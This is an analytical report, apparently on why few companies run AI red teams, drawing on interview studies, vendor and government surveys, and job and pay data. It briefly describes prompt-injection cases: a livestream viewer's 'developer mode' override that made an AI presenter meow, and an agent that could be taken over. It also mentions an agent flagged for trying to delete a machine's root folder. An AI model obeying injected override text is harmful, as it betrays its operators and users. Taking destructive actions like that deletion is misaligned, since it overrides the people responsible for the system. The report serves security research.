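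By 2026 the IBM developers knew much more. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect every step of its work from prompt injection. Another worried that a malicious prompt could let someone tamper with the agent's tools. But Lee and colleagues had recruited people with experience of such risks, at a company with an AI ethics board. Even so, nine of the 35 said they had little guidance and had to rely on their own judgement.

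The independent developers in China were more like the practitioners of 2020. Only one of the 28 brought up prompt injection without being asked, and 11 didn't recognise attacks such as evasion even when the interviewers named them. Zhang and colleagues found that the developers worried more about false or harmful answers, which their users complained about. One developer learned about prompt injection when a live stream viewer typed a comment that began with "developer mode" and told the AI presenter that it was now a cat and should meow 100 times, and the presenter started to meow.

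### What companies tested

Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed worked with security teams that inspected their systems and ran penetration tests on the infrastructure. Only one of the 21 had tested a model for the kinds of attack studied in adversarial machine learning. This is the closest thing in the interviews to a direct observation of the gap between penetration testing and AI red teaming.

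The ratio is weak evidence about other companies. Even if the 21 had been a random sample, one in 21 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%. The interviews do show that penetration tests of real machine learning systems sometimes leave out the model.

The developers tested their models' accuracy, and several also looked for odd inputs that caused errors, such as negative numbers or very long sentences. A data scientist who worked on car parts and financial forecasts offered colleagues a treat if they could break a new model. That is the right attitude for a red team, but five colleagues typing in whatever occurs to them are unlikely to find an input that an attacker has calculated to fool the model. Accuracy scores don't reveal this weakness either, since a model can do very well on ordinary inputs and fail on almost every malicious one.

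Wrong beliefs about attackers also made testing seem unnecessary. One participant's company let customers query its models over the internet. An attacker can often construct an evasion attack by sending queries and studying the answers, but the participant thought it would require access to the company's internal systems. A manager at a bank felt safe because they believed the security team would stop any intruder first. However, the bank's clients could already query its models, and a dishonest client might extract private data without breaking in.

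Many of the security staff whom Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed wrongly assumed that the algorithms in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, the popular libraries for building models, were already hardened against attacks. They were used to ordinary software, where a library from Google or Facebook has usually been tested heavily. But a library without bugs can still produce a model that is easy to fool, because the weakness lies in what the model has learned from its data. Ten of the 28 organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide robust models. Some developers were still making this assumption in 2026, when six of those in China told Zhang and colleagues that they added no checks of their own because they took reputable services to be secure.

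None of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored a model for attacks. Some watched for falling accuracy or waited for customers to complain, which might reveal a crude poisoning attack but would probably miss a few successful evasions. A company that doesn't look for attacks may see few of them even when they are happening, which weakens a common reason for not worrying. One of Bieringer and colleagues' participants, whose company let users upload images, wasn't concerned about poisoning because the company hadn't seen much of it.

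IBM's developers had moved some way past this by 2026. One found in testing that an outsider could take over an agent and, through it, the whole computer it ran on. The company's cybersecurity team also flagged that developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine. So at least one security team was watching what an agent did as well as the server it ran on. Even so, ten of the 35 developers told Lee and colleagues that they had trouble assessing risks at all. The developer of a legal agent found almost no way to check whether an answer was correct, and another couldn't get enough realistic examples from a client to test on. Both would have struggled to calculate an attack success rate.

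### Separate teams and work that nobody owns

The bank manager who relied on the security team had never worked on a project with it, and said the two groups lived in different worlds. Mink and colleagues found several such cases, as well as divisions between the teams doing machine learning work. Data scientists often didn't know how other teams had gathered or cleaned the data, and one data engineer didn't know much about the models that would use it. This makes poisoning particularly hard to deal with, because the attacker tampers with one team's data and the damage appears in another team's model. The people who trained the model tended to assume that data from inside the company was safe, without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

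Usually nobody in particular was responsible for the model's security. Only one participant reported a dedicated team for attacks on models. When asked who would handle a defence, the others named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the owner of the company, apparently without considering whether those people knew anything about machine learning. A few took some responsibility unasked, including a software engineer who removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right. Others did only the tasks their companies gave them, and people who work that way won't test a model unless it is someone's task, however conscientious they are.

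Four of the 15 participants interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues also thought attacks on models were a matter for clients or other teams. At IBM, 15 of the 35 developers described limits to their responsibility for risks, often because another team had built the component. One called himself "the tech guy" and left regulatory concerns to the organisation. Another depended on a tool with a known vulnerability. The team that owned the tool didn't consider the vulnerability a priority, so the developer had to find a way around it.

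The way companies divide their departments explains only part of this. The 28 developers in China had no departments, yet ten of them still passed responsibility to someone else, mainly the platforms whose models they used. Some of them thought a company as large as OpenAI should carry more of it. Putting security and machine learning staff in one team would therefore remove some of the confusion, but a company that buys its model could still assume the supplier has tested everything. The supplier can't test an application it has never seen, as Microsoft's distinction between a model and the application around it implies.

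Responsibility for security can be unclear in ordinary software too. Naji, Reichmann and colleagues (2025), in *It's not my responsibility to write them*, studied product managers, who decide what a piece of software should do. According to Zhang and colleagues, these managers knew about security but assumed that developers or security experts would take care of it. Yet companies buy penetration tests for ordinary software, so unclear responsibility among the people who build a product can't fully explain why few companies have an AI red team. The difference may be that security departments normally consider themselves responsible for websites and networks, even if the developers have forgotten about security, but not yet for models.

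### Time, money and the rewards for building models

Participants who liked the idea of defending their models often could not fit it into their work. One told Mink and colleagues that projects were too short for anyone to have the time or energy to develop defences. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and an analyst said a bank would refuse to use one because it would lose money. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat was serious enough to ruin the project. Several hoped the software they already used would include a ready-made defence. Free tools for testing and defending models existed, but none of the 21 participants knew of any.

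The military data scientist was the only participant to estimate the cost of expertise, saying that an adequate defence would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and millions of dollars a year, including all the resources they needed. If "millions" means at least two, that is at least half a million dollars per person, though not all of it is salary. This is one person's guess, from a field with unusually determined enemies, and it covers defending models, which is a bigger job than testing them. A company that already has penetration testers might add one specialist for much less. Still, the estimate helps to explain why a smaller business with two or three models would hesitate even if it took the threat seriously.

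Sambasivan and colleagues' 2021 interview study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, found that developers preferred building models to working on data. In Mink and colleagues' summary, AI practitioners put their effort into models and neglected the quality of their data, even in fields where mistakes could do serious harm, because they found checking and cleaning it laborious and unglamorous. Sambasivan and colleagues partly blamed university degrees, which gave data work little attention, and recommended compulsory courses in it.

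Some of this also applies to testing. Degree programs leave out attacks on models too, and good testing, like good data work, mostly prevents problems, which is hard to show a manager. The incentive to test may be even weaker than the incentive to clean data, because bad data tends to lower a model's accuracy, which companies measure, whereas an untested model can have excellent scores until someone attacks it. In Bieringer and colleagues' study, 13 of the 14 participants who answered said that performance was on their company's checklist for AI, and only six said that security was.

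The comparison with data work has limits. Cleaning data is dull, but plenty of people enjoy breaking things, as the offer of a treat for breaking a model suggests. Developers also usually have to prepare data themselves or work closely with those who do, but a company can give testing to separate staff with their own managers and their own definition of success, as companies already do with penetration testing. So the finding helps explain why developers don't attack their own models, but explains less well why companies don't hire somebody else to do it. Mink and colleagues report pressure from deadlines, budgets and accuracy targets, but not whether companies promote or pay people less for security work.

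The IBM interviews suggest that the pressure continued after knowledge improved. Of the 35 developers, 22 told Lee and colleagues that reducing risks added to engineering costs, and ten said that it competed with business priorities. Many of the available controls gave the agent fewer tools or less freedom, which made it less useful. Developers paid more attention to a risk if it threatened the agent's performance or put off users, and 11 prioritized risks of breaking a law or regulation. One developer ranked leaks of personal data highly because clients always asked about them.

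### Missing knowledge, or missing reasons to acquire it

Lack of knowledge seems the obvious reason few companies had an AI red team, judging by the evidence from 2020 to 2023. Most organisations had no working knowledge of the attacks, and practitioners misunderstood what an attacker needed and didn't know that tools existed. Some of this would have been easy to fix. Several people wanted to learn more as soon as the interviewers explained the subject, and some of Bieringer and colleagues' participants asked after the interview how to defend against particular attacks.

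But these people were constantly learning new techniques. They hadn't learned about attacks on models because no employer, client or examiner had asked them to. The one clear exception in Mink and colleagues' study is the military data scientist, who said such attacks happened all the time in defence work. No other participant had been assigned to defend a model or had expert colleagues. The threat was plain to that participant's employer, which had found experts despite the expense. A single case can't prove much, but it fits the idea that ignorance elsewhere was largely due to weak demand.

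The newer studies also suggest that a lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle. IBM's developers understood many of the risks and still ran into costs, deadlines and unclear ownership. *We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) studied privacy risks among AI developers in Europe. According to Zhang and colleagues, those developers knew about advanced risks but struggled to put protection into practice. That could still be a lack of skill, since a developer can know that an attack exists without being able to carry it out or stop it. Thirteen of the IBM developers also said that mature controls for agents didn't exist yet, which more motivation in one product team wouldn't change.

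Interviewees may also blame a lack of time or suitable tools because that is easier than admitting to a researcher that their company doesn't care. This bias would make skills and tools look more important than they are. However, one of Mink and colleagues' participants did say that nobody at the companies where he worked cared about protecting models.

Lack of motivation is sometimes reasonable. Seven of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models, and some may have been right. Several people in Mink and colleagues' sample built models that forecast sales or finances from a company's own records. Outsiders usually can't query such a model or add to its data, and would gain little if they could, so an AI red team would be a waste of money. But one of Bieringer and colleagues' participants, who worked in cybersecurity,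 had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud, probably without knowing that the technique had a name. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can move money is a more attractive target than a sales forecast, so the participants' doubts from 2020 may not apply to companies that use agents now.

The interviews don't show whether companies have weighed these risks and decided against testing, or have never considered the matter. Most of the participants were developers or security staff, who could say that there was no budget for testing but hadn't made that decision. Eight of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed were managers, but they worked at companies with fewer than 200 employees, which would be unlikely to have a separate AI red team anyway. None of these studies focused on the CISOs and other executives at large companies who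 could have funded such a team but chose not to or never considered it.

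## Surveys of how many companies test their AI, and what stops the rest

Surveys include the executives missing from the interviews. In 2025 and 2026, at least nine surveys covered how companies secure their AI, but none published a figure for AI red teams in the strict sense. They counted security teams, assessments, budgets and various kinds of test, so their results vary widely. The closest figure is that 10% of companies have a dedicated AI security team. The share with an AI red team is probably lower, because a security team may not test AI by attacking it.

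### Surveys by governments and non-profits

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has the best figure for ordinary penetration testing. It surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses by telephone and online between August and December 2025, and 13% had carried out a penetration test in the previous 12 months, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, so a typical business without an AI red team doesn't pay for penetration tests either.

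In the same survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had practices or processes to manage the cyber risks. A rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot would presumably count as a practice, so the share that attack their own AI is probably much smaller. The 24% and the 13% don't show that AI gets more testing than websites, because the AI question is far broader and leaves out businesses with no interest in AI.

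The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) covers a more senior and international group. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector leaders from 92 countries took part. In 2026, 64% said their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations assess them once.

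The Forum doesn't sell security tests, so it has less reason than a vendor to make companies look careless. But reading a supplier's security certificate could count as a process, and part of the increase may come from a change in who answered. Among respondents who rated their own organisation as highly resilient, 71% reported regular reviews of AI tools, compared with 20% of those who rated it insufficiently resilient. Some of that difference could be optimism, since people who think well of their security may answer generously about AI too. The more useful result is that about a third of organisations had no process at all, since few of those are likely to have had an AI red team.

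Specialist security teams are uncommon in other areas too. Only 20% of organisations with industrial equipment to protect told the World Economic Forum that they had a dedicated security team for it. Security people have worried about attacks on industrial control systems for much longer than about attacks on language models, so the 10% figure for AI is less surprising.

### Surveys by companies that sell security

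The 10% comes from SandboxAQ, a company with a cybersecurity business, which surveyed 102 senior security leaders in the US and EU in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t* reports that 79% of their organisations were running AI in production and 28% had carried out a full security assessment focused on it. In most of the organisations, ordinary IT or security staff looked after AI. Even if the 102 were a random sample, the true share with a dedicated team could be from about 5% to 17%.

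SandboxAQ's survey results also changed as they were reported. Help Net Security first says that 6% of organisations have a comprehensive security strategy for AI, and later that they have AI-specific protections across both their IT and AI systems. Marc Manzano, who runs SandboxAQ's cybersecurity group, told the site that 6% had "any kind of AI security controls". A company with a few controls but no overall strategy would count towards the 6% only under Manzano's description. He also said that fewer than 30% had assessed the risk of their AI, but the survey question was about full assessments, so the figure leaves out any companies that had done only a partial one.

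The *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) from Pentera, which sells automated security testing, has much higher figures. In December 2025 a research firm surveyed 300 senior IT and security executives for Pentera, all at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. Every company budgeted more than $50,000 a year for penetration testing, the average budget was about $300,000, and 52% of the companies had their testers test AI systems.

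This is the only one of the surveys that allows a fairly direct comparison between ordinary penetration testing and AI testing. Practically all large American companies buy penetration tests, and about half include AI in them. However, a tester could check an AI system's servers and permissions without attacking the model. Two-thirds of the executives also had little or no visibility into where their companies used AI, which prevents them from arranging tests of the systems they don't know about.

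Pentera also asked which AI-related scenarios the companies' red teams or other attack programmes tested. Prompt injection or other manipulation of language models was chosen by 68%, which is odd if only 52% send penetration testers to their AI systems. Some companies may have a red team that works separately from the penetration testers, or respondents may have ticked boxes too readily in a survey that took about eight minutes. Only 4% had added no AI scenarios, but the other 96% don't necessarily test their AI. The most common scenario, at 72%, was phishing and impersonation with AI-generated material, which tests the employees who receive it.

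Applause, which sells software testing, found that 33% of organisations use red team testing when they develop AI applications, according to ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws*. Applause recommends red teaming as a way to find bias and inaccuracy, so a group that checks a chatbot for offensive replies would probably count as a red team. The article opens by saying that only a third of organisations have "adequate testing practices", which is not the same as using red team testing.

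The lowest figure for red teaming, 6% of education organisations, is also the least reliable. It comes from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025), which draws on a survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders by a company that sells data security software. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* reports the figure, but its headline gives it as 6% of "student-facing systems", although Kiteworks counted organisations.

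The survey covered ten industries, with an average of about 22 respondents each. The other percentages THE Journal gives for education (84%, 79%, 74% and 68%) are all consistent with a group of 19. In a group that size, the 6% that had done red-teaming would be a single organisation, if one or two others skipped the question. If one in 18 had done red-teaming, the true share could be anything from nearly zero to 27%.

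Kiteworks also found that 40% of organisations had a "kill switch", a means of quickly stopping an AI agent that misbehaves. A few months later, Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), based on a new survey of 459 people, found that 30% had "formally deployed" one. The drop is probably due to a different sample, or to the word "formally" leading some people to answer no, rather than to companies removing their kill switches.

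### Results that are easy to misread

The figure most likely to mislead is from the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation. The institute announced that red teaming had gone from a minority to a majority practice in a single year, with 61% of practitioners now using AI in red team work, up from 33% in 2025. These practitioners use AI to attack networks, websites and employees, and may never attack an AI system. The 33% is also Applause's figure for red teaming of AI applications, which makes the two even easier to confuse.

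Kroll (2026), an advisory firm that sells AI security services, surveyed 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers in ten countries. Their organisations spent an average of 13% of their AI budgets on "using AI to test security controls or to test the models themselves". Because this figure combines two activities, a bank that used AI to scan its own network but never tested its fraud model could report a large share. ISACA, a professional association, found in its 2026 poll that 12% of respondents' organisations had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Such tests check whether staff can stop an AI system but don't involve attacking it.

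| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, official statistics | 2,112 UK businesses, random sample | A penetration test in the past 12 months | 13% |
| UK government, same survey | Businesses using, adopting or considering AI (31% of the total) | Practices or processes to manage AI cyber risks | 24% |
| World Economic Forum, non-profit | 804 leaders in 92 countries | A process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment | 64% |
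| SandboxAQ, security vendor, reported by Help Net Security | 102 security leaders, US and EU | A dedicated AI security team | 10% |
| SandboxAQ, same survey | Same | A full security assessment focused on AI | 28% |
| Pentera, testing vendor | 300 executives at large US companies | Penetration testers directed at AI systems | 52% |
| Applause, testing vendor, reported by ITPro | Organisations that develop software | Red team testing of AI applications, including for bias | 33% |
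| Kiteworks, data security vendor | 225 security, IT and risk leaders | AI red-teaming, education only | 6% |
| Kroll, advisory firm | 1,000 security decision-makers, ten countries | Share of AI budget spent on testing with AI or testing models | 13% on average |
| ISACA, professional association | Respondents to its 2026 AI poll | A documented and regularly tested way to shut AI down | 12% |
| SANS Institute, training organisation, with 14 corporate sponsors | 536 security and IT practitioners | Use of AI in red team work | 61% |

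Sponsorship doesn't push every figure in the same direction. Most of the sponsors sell something that a worried executive might buy, which gives them a reason to publish low figures, but a vendor can also win customers by persuading them that their competitors already test. Pentera sells testing, reports more of it than SandboxAQ or Applause, and presents its report as a benchmark for comparison with peers. Differences in survey wording and company size probably explain more of the spread.

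A reasonable guess is that no more than one in ten large companies had an AI red team in late 2025, while about half had included AI in some kind of security test. Among businesses of all sizes, the share with an AI red team is probably well under 1%, since few small firms have any red team.

### The obstacles that companies name

Pentera asked the executives to choose their two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half chose a lack of internal expertise, and 48% chose a lack of visibility into how the company uses AI. Fewer chose a lack of dedicated tools (36%), unclear testing methods (30%) or a limited budget (17%). No more than 12% chose a shortage of staff, and no more than 12% said AI security wasn't their top priority.

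Ryan Dory, a director at Pentera, concluded in The Hacker News that the main barrier is skills, not budget, and that many organisations seem willing to invest. This reads too much into the question. The percentages add up to 199%, so almost everyone chose two barriers, and an executive who considered money the third biggest problem couldn't report it. The 83% who didn't choose money ranked other problems above it, but may still have lacked money.

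The larger problem is that the people who reported a lack of expertise have a lot of influence over whom their companies hire. Suppose a CISO wants someone who can attack a language model. If the company advertises the job at a good salary and nobody suitable applies, the obstacle is skills. If good candidates apply but want more than the company will pay, the CISO could honestly blame either skills or budget. If the CISO never advertised the job because other work came first, the company lacks expertise because it decided to spend its money elsewhere. A CISO in any of these cases could report a lack of expertise. Pentera didn't report how many of the companies had tried to hire, and telling these cases apart requires data on vacancies and pay.

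Many CISOs need approval for a new post, and a chief executive may agree to a one-off test much more readily than to another permanent salary. Pentera's question about overall security spending left out salaries, so some respondents may have taken "limited budget" to mean money for software and contractors. If they did, a refusal to fund new posts would appear in the survey as a lack of expertise.

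Other answers in Pentera's survey suggest that AI security has to compete for money with the security department's other work. Only 1% of the companies had a separate budget for AI security, though 21% expected to add one within a year. The remaining 78% paid for it out of broader security budgets. Those budgets were growing, and about 70% of companies planned to spend more on penetration tests in 2026. But fewer than one in five executives listed AI among the three targets that worried them most. They named identity systems, cloud services and websites much more often.

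Ranking AI below the cloud as a security priority is some evidence that companies consider the risk small. Few executives will tell a survey that AI security isn't a priority, since that sounds irresponsible. They are more willing to rank it below the cloud, which has much the same effect on the budget.

The low figure for a shortage of staff suggests that many executives think they have enough people, but that those people don't know enough about AI. If so, training some of the penetration testers might be enough. Hiring wouldn't necessarily help the 30% who complained of unclear testing methods, because the methods are still unsettled.

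Kroll got quite different answers when it asked what prevented greater investment in AI security. Nine in ten respondents named some barrier. Unclear return on the money, executives' poor understanding of the risks, and a belief that current measures were sufficient together made up 40% of the barriers named. All three concern whether the spending is worthwhile rather than a shortage of skilled people.

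The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone asked about securing AI is likely to mention skills and tools, while a question about investment is more likely to get answers about money and persuasion. Both results could describe the same company, if its executives see no clear return from testing AI and so never approve hiring a specialist.

Security leaders also complain about a shortage of skills in general. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 45% named a lack of cyber skills and expertise among the main challenges to their organisation's resilience, with no reference to AI red teaming. Because the questions differ, the surveys can't show exactly how much of Pentera's 50% is specific to AI, but it may not be much.

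### Two older questionnaires from academics

Before chatbots became popular, two groups of academics surveyed the people who build machine learning systems. Neither group sold security products, and both published far more about their methods than the vendors do. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but the academics asked about things the newer surveys leave out, including what the attacks on models had been.

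*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey run from July to October 2020. Later papers disagree about the survey's size, probably because the original gives several numbers. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey, 94 completed it, and the researchers then removed the students, which left 83 practitioners. The 41 company respondents and 32 students in an earlier pilot don't belong in this total.

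About 24% of the 83 respondents had never heard of any of four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, even though the questionnaire explained each one. Yet 65% said that securing their models was important or very important. Boenisch and colleagues found practically no correlation between how important people considered security and how much they knew about it. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that report widespread concern about AI, since concern evidently doesn't make people learn about the attacks.

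Experience with machine learning was more clearly linked to knowledge. The researchers detected no link between knowledge and academic degrees or company size. Only 30% of respondents had learned about the security or privacy of machine learning at university. Most had learned through practice or taught themselves.

Respondents knew the survey's subject from the start and received no payment, so they were probably already interested in it. Practitioners in general may have known even less. The respondent whose remark gave the paper its title had a reasonable excuse, though, because those systems were mainly for research, not production.

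In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. The two lead researchers had also conducted the interviews at small European companies. The team recruited participants through its own contacts and online communities, including one for users of a toolkit for attacking and defending models, so this sample probably also knew more than most practitioners.

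Their questionnaire included an invented attack, in which someone alters training data to delete a model that doesn't yet exist. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it. The vendors' surveys could easily contain similar noise. Pentera randomised the order of most answers, which is good practice, but doesn't describe using a trap question like this.

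Grosse and colleagues asked whether anyone had ever got around the respondent's AI systems. Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said yes. The researchers read their descriptions and found that only five (3.6% of all respondents) involved an attack on a model or its training data. Six described data breaches and four ordinary cyberattacks, such as criminals hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine were blank or too vague to classify. If all nine were attacks on models, the share would rise to 10%.

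Even the five cases are doubtful. Two concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused them deliberately. In the most convincing case, employees of a partner company who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, and delayed or sabotaged the work. A penetration test of the company's servers wouldn't have found that, and an AI red team might not have either unless it looked into who supplied the labels.

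The difference between 17.3% and 3.6% is a reason for caution about newer claims. Kroll reports that 76% of organisations had a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years. A large increase is plausible, because companies use far more AI than they did in 2022, but an "incident involving AI" could include an employee pasting a confidential document into a chatbot. Without descriptions like those Grosse and colleagues collected, nobody can say how many of the 76% had an attack that an AI red team might have prevented.

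Respondents also gave reasons for dismissing attacks. Some were sound, such as the clinical researchers' point that they produced all of their own training data. Others showed the same confusion found in the interviews. When Grosse and colleagues asked about evasion, five people answered with arguments about their training data, and another relied on access controls and encryption.

Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven kinds of protective measure, such as documentation or an incident response plan, each organisation had. Organisations had more measures if someone had already got around their AI, if the respondent expected an attack in the coming year, or if they had used models in production for longer. Knowledge of adversarial machine learning was also associated with more measures, but the organisation's size made no significant difference.

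This fits the idea that companies protect their models once they see a threat, as Microsoft did with its software after Code Red. The relationship could also run the other way, because a company that monitors its models is more likely to notice that someone has got around them. Knowledge mattered too, so the result doesn't rule out a shortage of skills. But it is evidence against the simplest budget explanation, that companies protect their AI if they are large enough to afford it.

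## Job and training data on people who know both security and machine learning

The surveys couldn't show whether companies that lack expertise had tried to hire, but data on jobs and pay can help. Economists define a labour shortage as employers wanting to hire more people at the going wage than are willing to take the work. Posts stay open, and employers raise pay to compete for candidates. Higher pay leads some employers to stop trying to hire, and eventually attracts more people into the field.

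Suppose 100 companies would each hire one AI red-team specialist at $150,000 a year, but only 60 qualified people would take the job at that pay, leaving 40 posts open. If pay rises to $200,000, perhaps 20 companies drop out and 20 more people apply, so 80 people fill 80 posts. The shortage is over, but the 20 companies that dropped out still have no specialist, and their executives may still say in surveys that they can't find the skills.

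The signs of a shortage are posts that stay open and pay that rises faster than in similar jobs. High pay alone doesn't show one, since some work pays well simply because it takes years to learn. If companies just aren't creating posts, there should be few adverts, employers should fill the posts fairly easily, and pay should stay flat. The best evidence would be how long AI red-team posts stay open, how many qualified applicants each one gets, and how pay for the same job has changed over several years. These figures are hard to find for such a small occupation, so most of the evidence comes from security work in general.

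### What ISC2's respondents need and what they can hire

ISC2, a professional association that certifies security workers, used to estimate the world's "workforce gap" by subtracting the number of people already working in security from the number that survey respondents said their organisations needed. According to ASIS International, the number needed rose from 9.5 million in 2023 to 10.2 million in 2024, and the gap grew by 19%. Over roughly the same period, LinkedIn's count of new security job adverts fell in many countries, including the US. The gap measured need rather than demand in the economist's sense, because managers can need more people without having permission to hire them.

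ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) left out the workforce gap estimate because respondents had begun to rank a lack of skills above a lack of people. The survey reached 16,029 security workers in July and August 2025. AI was the skill their teams most often lacked, at 41%, compared with 28% for application security. When asked what caused their skills shortages, 30% said they couldn't find people with the right skills, 29% didn't have the budget to hire enough people, and 10% could find the right people but couldn't afford them. Respondents could apparently give more than one cause, so these percentages can't simply be added together, but money seems to matter about as much as scarcity.

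Over the previous year, 39% of respondents' organisations had frozen security hiring. The figure was 49% among organisations with at least 10,000 employees, which are the most able to afford an AI red team.

The 41% also covers much more than attacking models. When ISC2 asked which AI skills mattered most, 42% chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, and 35% chose defending AI models from attack. Security workers may also overestimate the demand. Among those not involved in hiring, 44% thought AI skills were in high demand, but only 27% of hiring managers prioritized them.

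Two newer surveys also report a general lack of skills. In SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills, though SANS sells training and so has a commercial interest in this finding. Mushegian (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the cybersecurity skills gap*, reports a survey by the security vendor Barracuda in which 94% of respondents had skills gaps, yet 56% had seen job cuts linked to AI. Both can be true if the people who left didn't have the missing skills, but one wouldn't expect these cuts if the problem were simply a shortage of workers.

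### Vacancies and pay in ordinary security work

The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* comes closer to an economist's test because it combines job adverts with questions about jobs that firms struggled to fill. It distinguishes a skills gap, where workers or applicants lack skills the job requires, from a skills shortage, where there are too few skilled people.

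In 2024 the shortage was easing. Adverts for jobs mainly about security fell by 33%, to 32,370. Among security firms that had tried to recruit, the share with at least one hard-to-fill post fell from 70% to 54%. The advertised pay premium over other IT work also fell, from 25% to 12%. That last figure is shaky, because it compares advertised security pay with what IT workers actually earned, and the advert database had changed how it collected salaries. Taken at face value, the premiums imply that median security pay stayed at about £55,000 while median IT pay rose from £44,100 to £48,900, which would be unusual if employers were desperate for security staff.

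Firms still found a third of their vacancies hard to fill, mostly those for people with about three to five years' experience. The share of security firms whose own staff lacked technical skills had also risen from 18% to 28% over four years of reports. A country can therefore have enough security workers but too few who can do the newer kinds of work.

Penetration testing is a small occupation too, accounting for 2% of the adverts with a recognisable job title. Of the 62 firms with hard-to-fill posts, 16% (about ten) had trouble filling security testing jobs. Employers told the government's researchers that penetration testers were harder to keep than other staff because so many companies wanted them. A company that moves its best tester to AI work may therefore have trouble replacing that person.

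The security job market has picked up since 2024. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, produced with a group of other large employers, found 9.5% more security job adverts in the G7 between October 2025 and March 2026 than a year earlier.

### Adverts that mention AI

Over the same period, the share of G7 security adverts that required AI skills doubled from 14.2% to 28.5%. The UK study found only 4% in 2024, or 1,335 adverts. Growth can't explain most of that difference, since Cisco's figure was already 14.2% in the winter of 2024–25. The two studies probably searched for different words, and both would have counted an advert for an analyst who uses an AI tool to sort alerts.

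Cisco's closest figure is for adverts tagged as involving AI agents, of which 55% mentioned automation in Python, 42% the security of models, and 27% AI red teaming. Cisco doesn't give the number of adverts in this group. If 27% of the UK's 1,335 adverts had involved AI red teaming, which is probably an overestimate, that would have been about 360 posts in a year, compared with around 143,000 security workers in the country.

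The small number of job posts suggests weak demand, though some employers may not advertise because they expect no suitable applicants. If that were common, the companies that did advertise would probably have to pay far more than usual.

The only direct count is in Security Careers Help's *What 640 cybersecurity job postings reveal*, which found 35 adverts for AI red teaming or adversarial testing, or 5.5% of its sample. That is more than twice the share of UK adverts that were for penetration testers of any kind. The site is anonymous, and its sample may well over-represent new and fashionable jobs, so the UK figures are a safer guide.

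*What 5,197 Job Postings Reveal About AppSec Hiring*, by the application security vendor Pixee, found that about 21% of the job descriptions it examined in detail mentioned AI. Half of the roles required senior experience, and only 1.9% were open to beginners, compared with 17% of UK security adverts in general. Cisco found a similar preference across the G7, where adverts with senior titles grew by 65% in a year and those with junior titles by about 6%. Employers who want someone to attack AI systems will often compete for the same experienced people, and few companies are training others to succeed them.

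### Pay, and who can outbid whom

Companies pay somewhat more for AI skills. Cisco found that median pay in US security adverts requiring these skills was 14.9% above the median for all security adverts. Pixee found a premium of 10.9% for application security jobs that mention AI. Part of each premium may reflect seniority or location. Each figure is also a single measurement, so neither can show whether the premium is rising. That trend would distinguish a shortage from a job that has always paid well.

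Pay figures specifically for AI red-team jobs come from weaker sources. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* cites a SANS Institute estimate, and Orbyt's *AI Security Roles* is a job board's list. For comparison, Bennett's *AI safety, trust and integrity roles proliferate as a standalone career track* (2026) gives the pay range OpenAI advertises for machine learning engineers who identify and prevent misuse of its products.

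| Job | Annual pay in dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI red team or adversarial testing, 35 adverts | 130,000 on average | Security Careers Help |
| AI security and red-teaming specialist | 145,000 to 255,000, median 195,000 | Orbyt |
| AI red team lead | 156,000 to 260,000, median 200,000 | Orbyt |
| AI red team specialist | Up to 220,000 | ITPro, from SANS |
| Machine learning engineer, OpenAI integrity team | 266,000 to 555,000, plus shares | Bennett |

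A salary of about $195,000 is far below the half a million dollars or more per person that a military data scientist implied in an interview with Mink and colleagues. Even so, one specialist at that salary would cost nearly two-thirds of the roughly $300,000 a year that large US companies in Pentera's survey budgeted for all their penetration testing, before any tools or benefits.

The bottom of OpenAI's pay range is above the top of Orbyt's range for a red team lead. The jobs differ, and OpenAI's are in San Francisco, where pay is high. But someone with the machine learning skills to attack models could often apply for either, so the comparison suggests that leading AI developers can outbid most other companies for people who come from machine learning. Bennett, writing for a job board, describes red-teaming roles as underfilled, which would be evidence of a shortage if figures on how long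 the posts stay open confirmed it.

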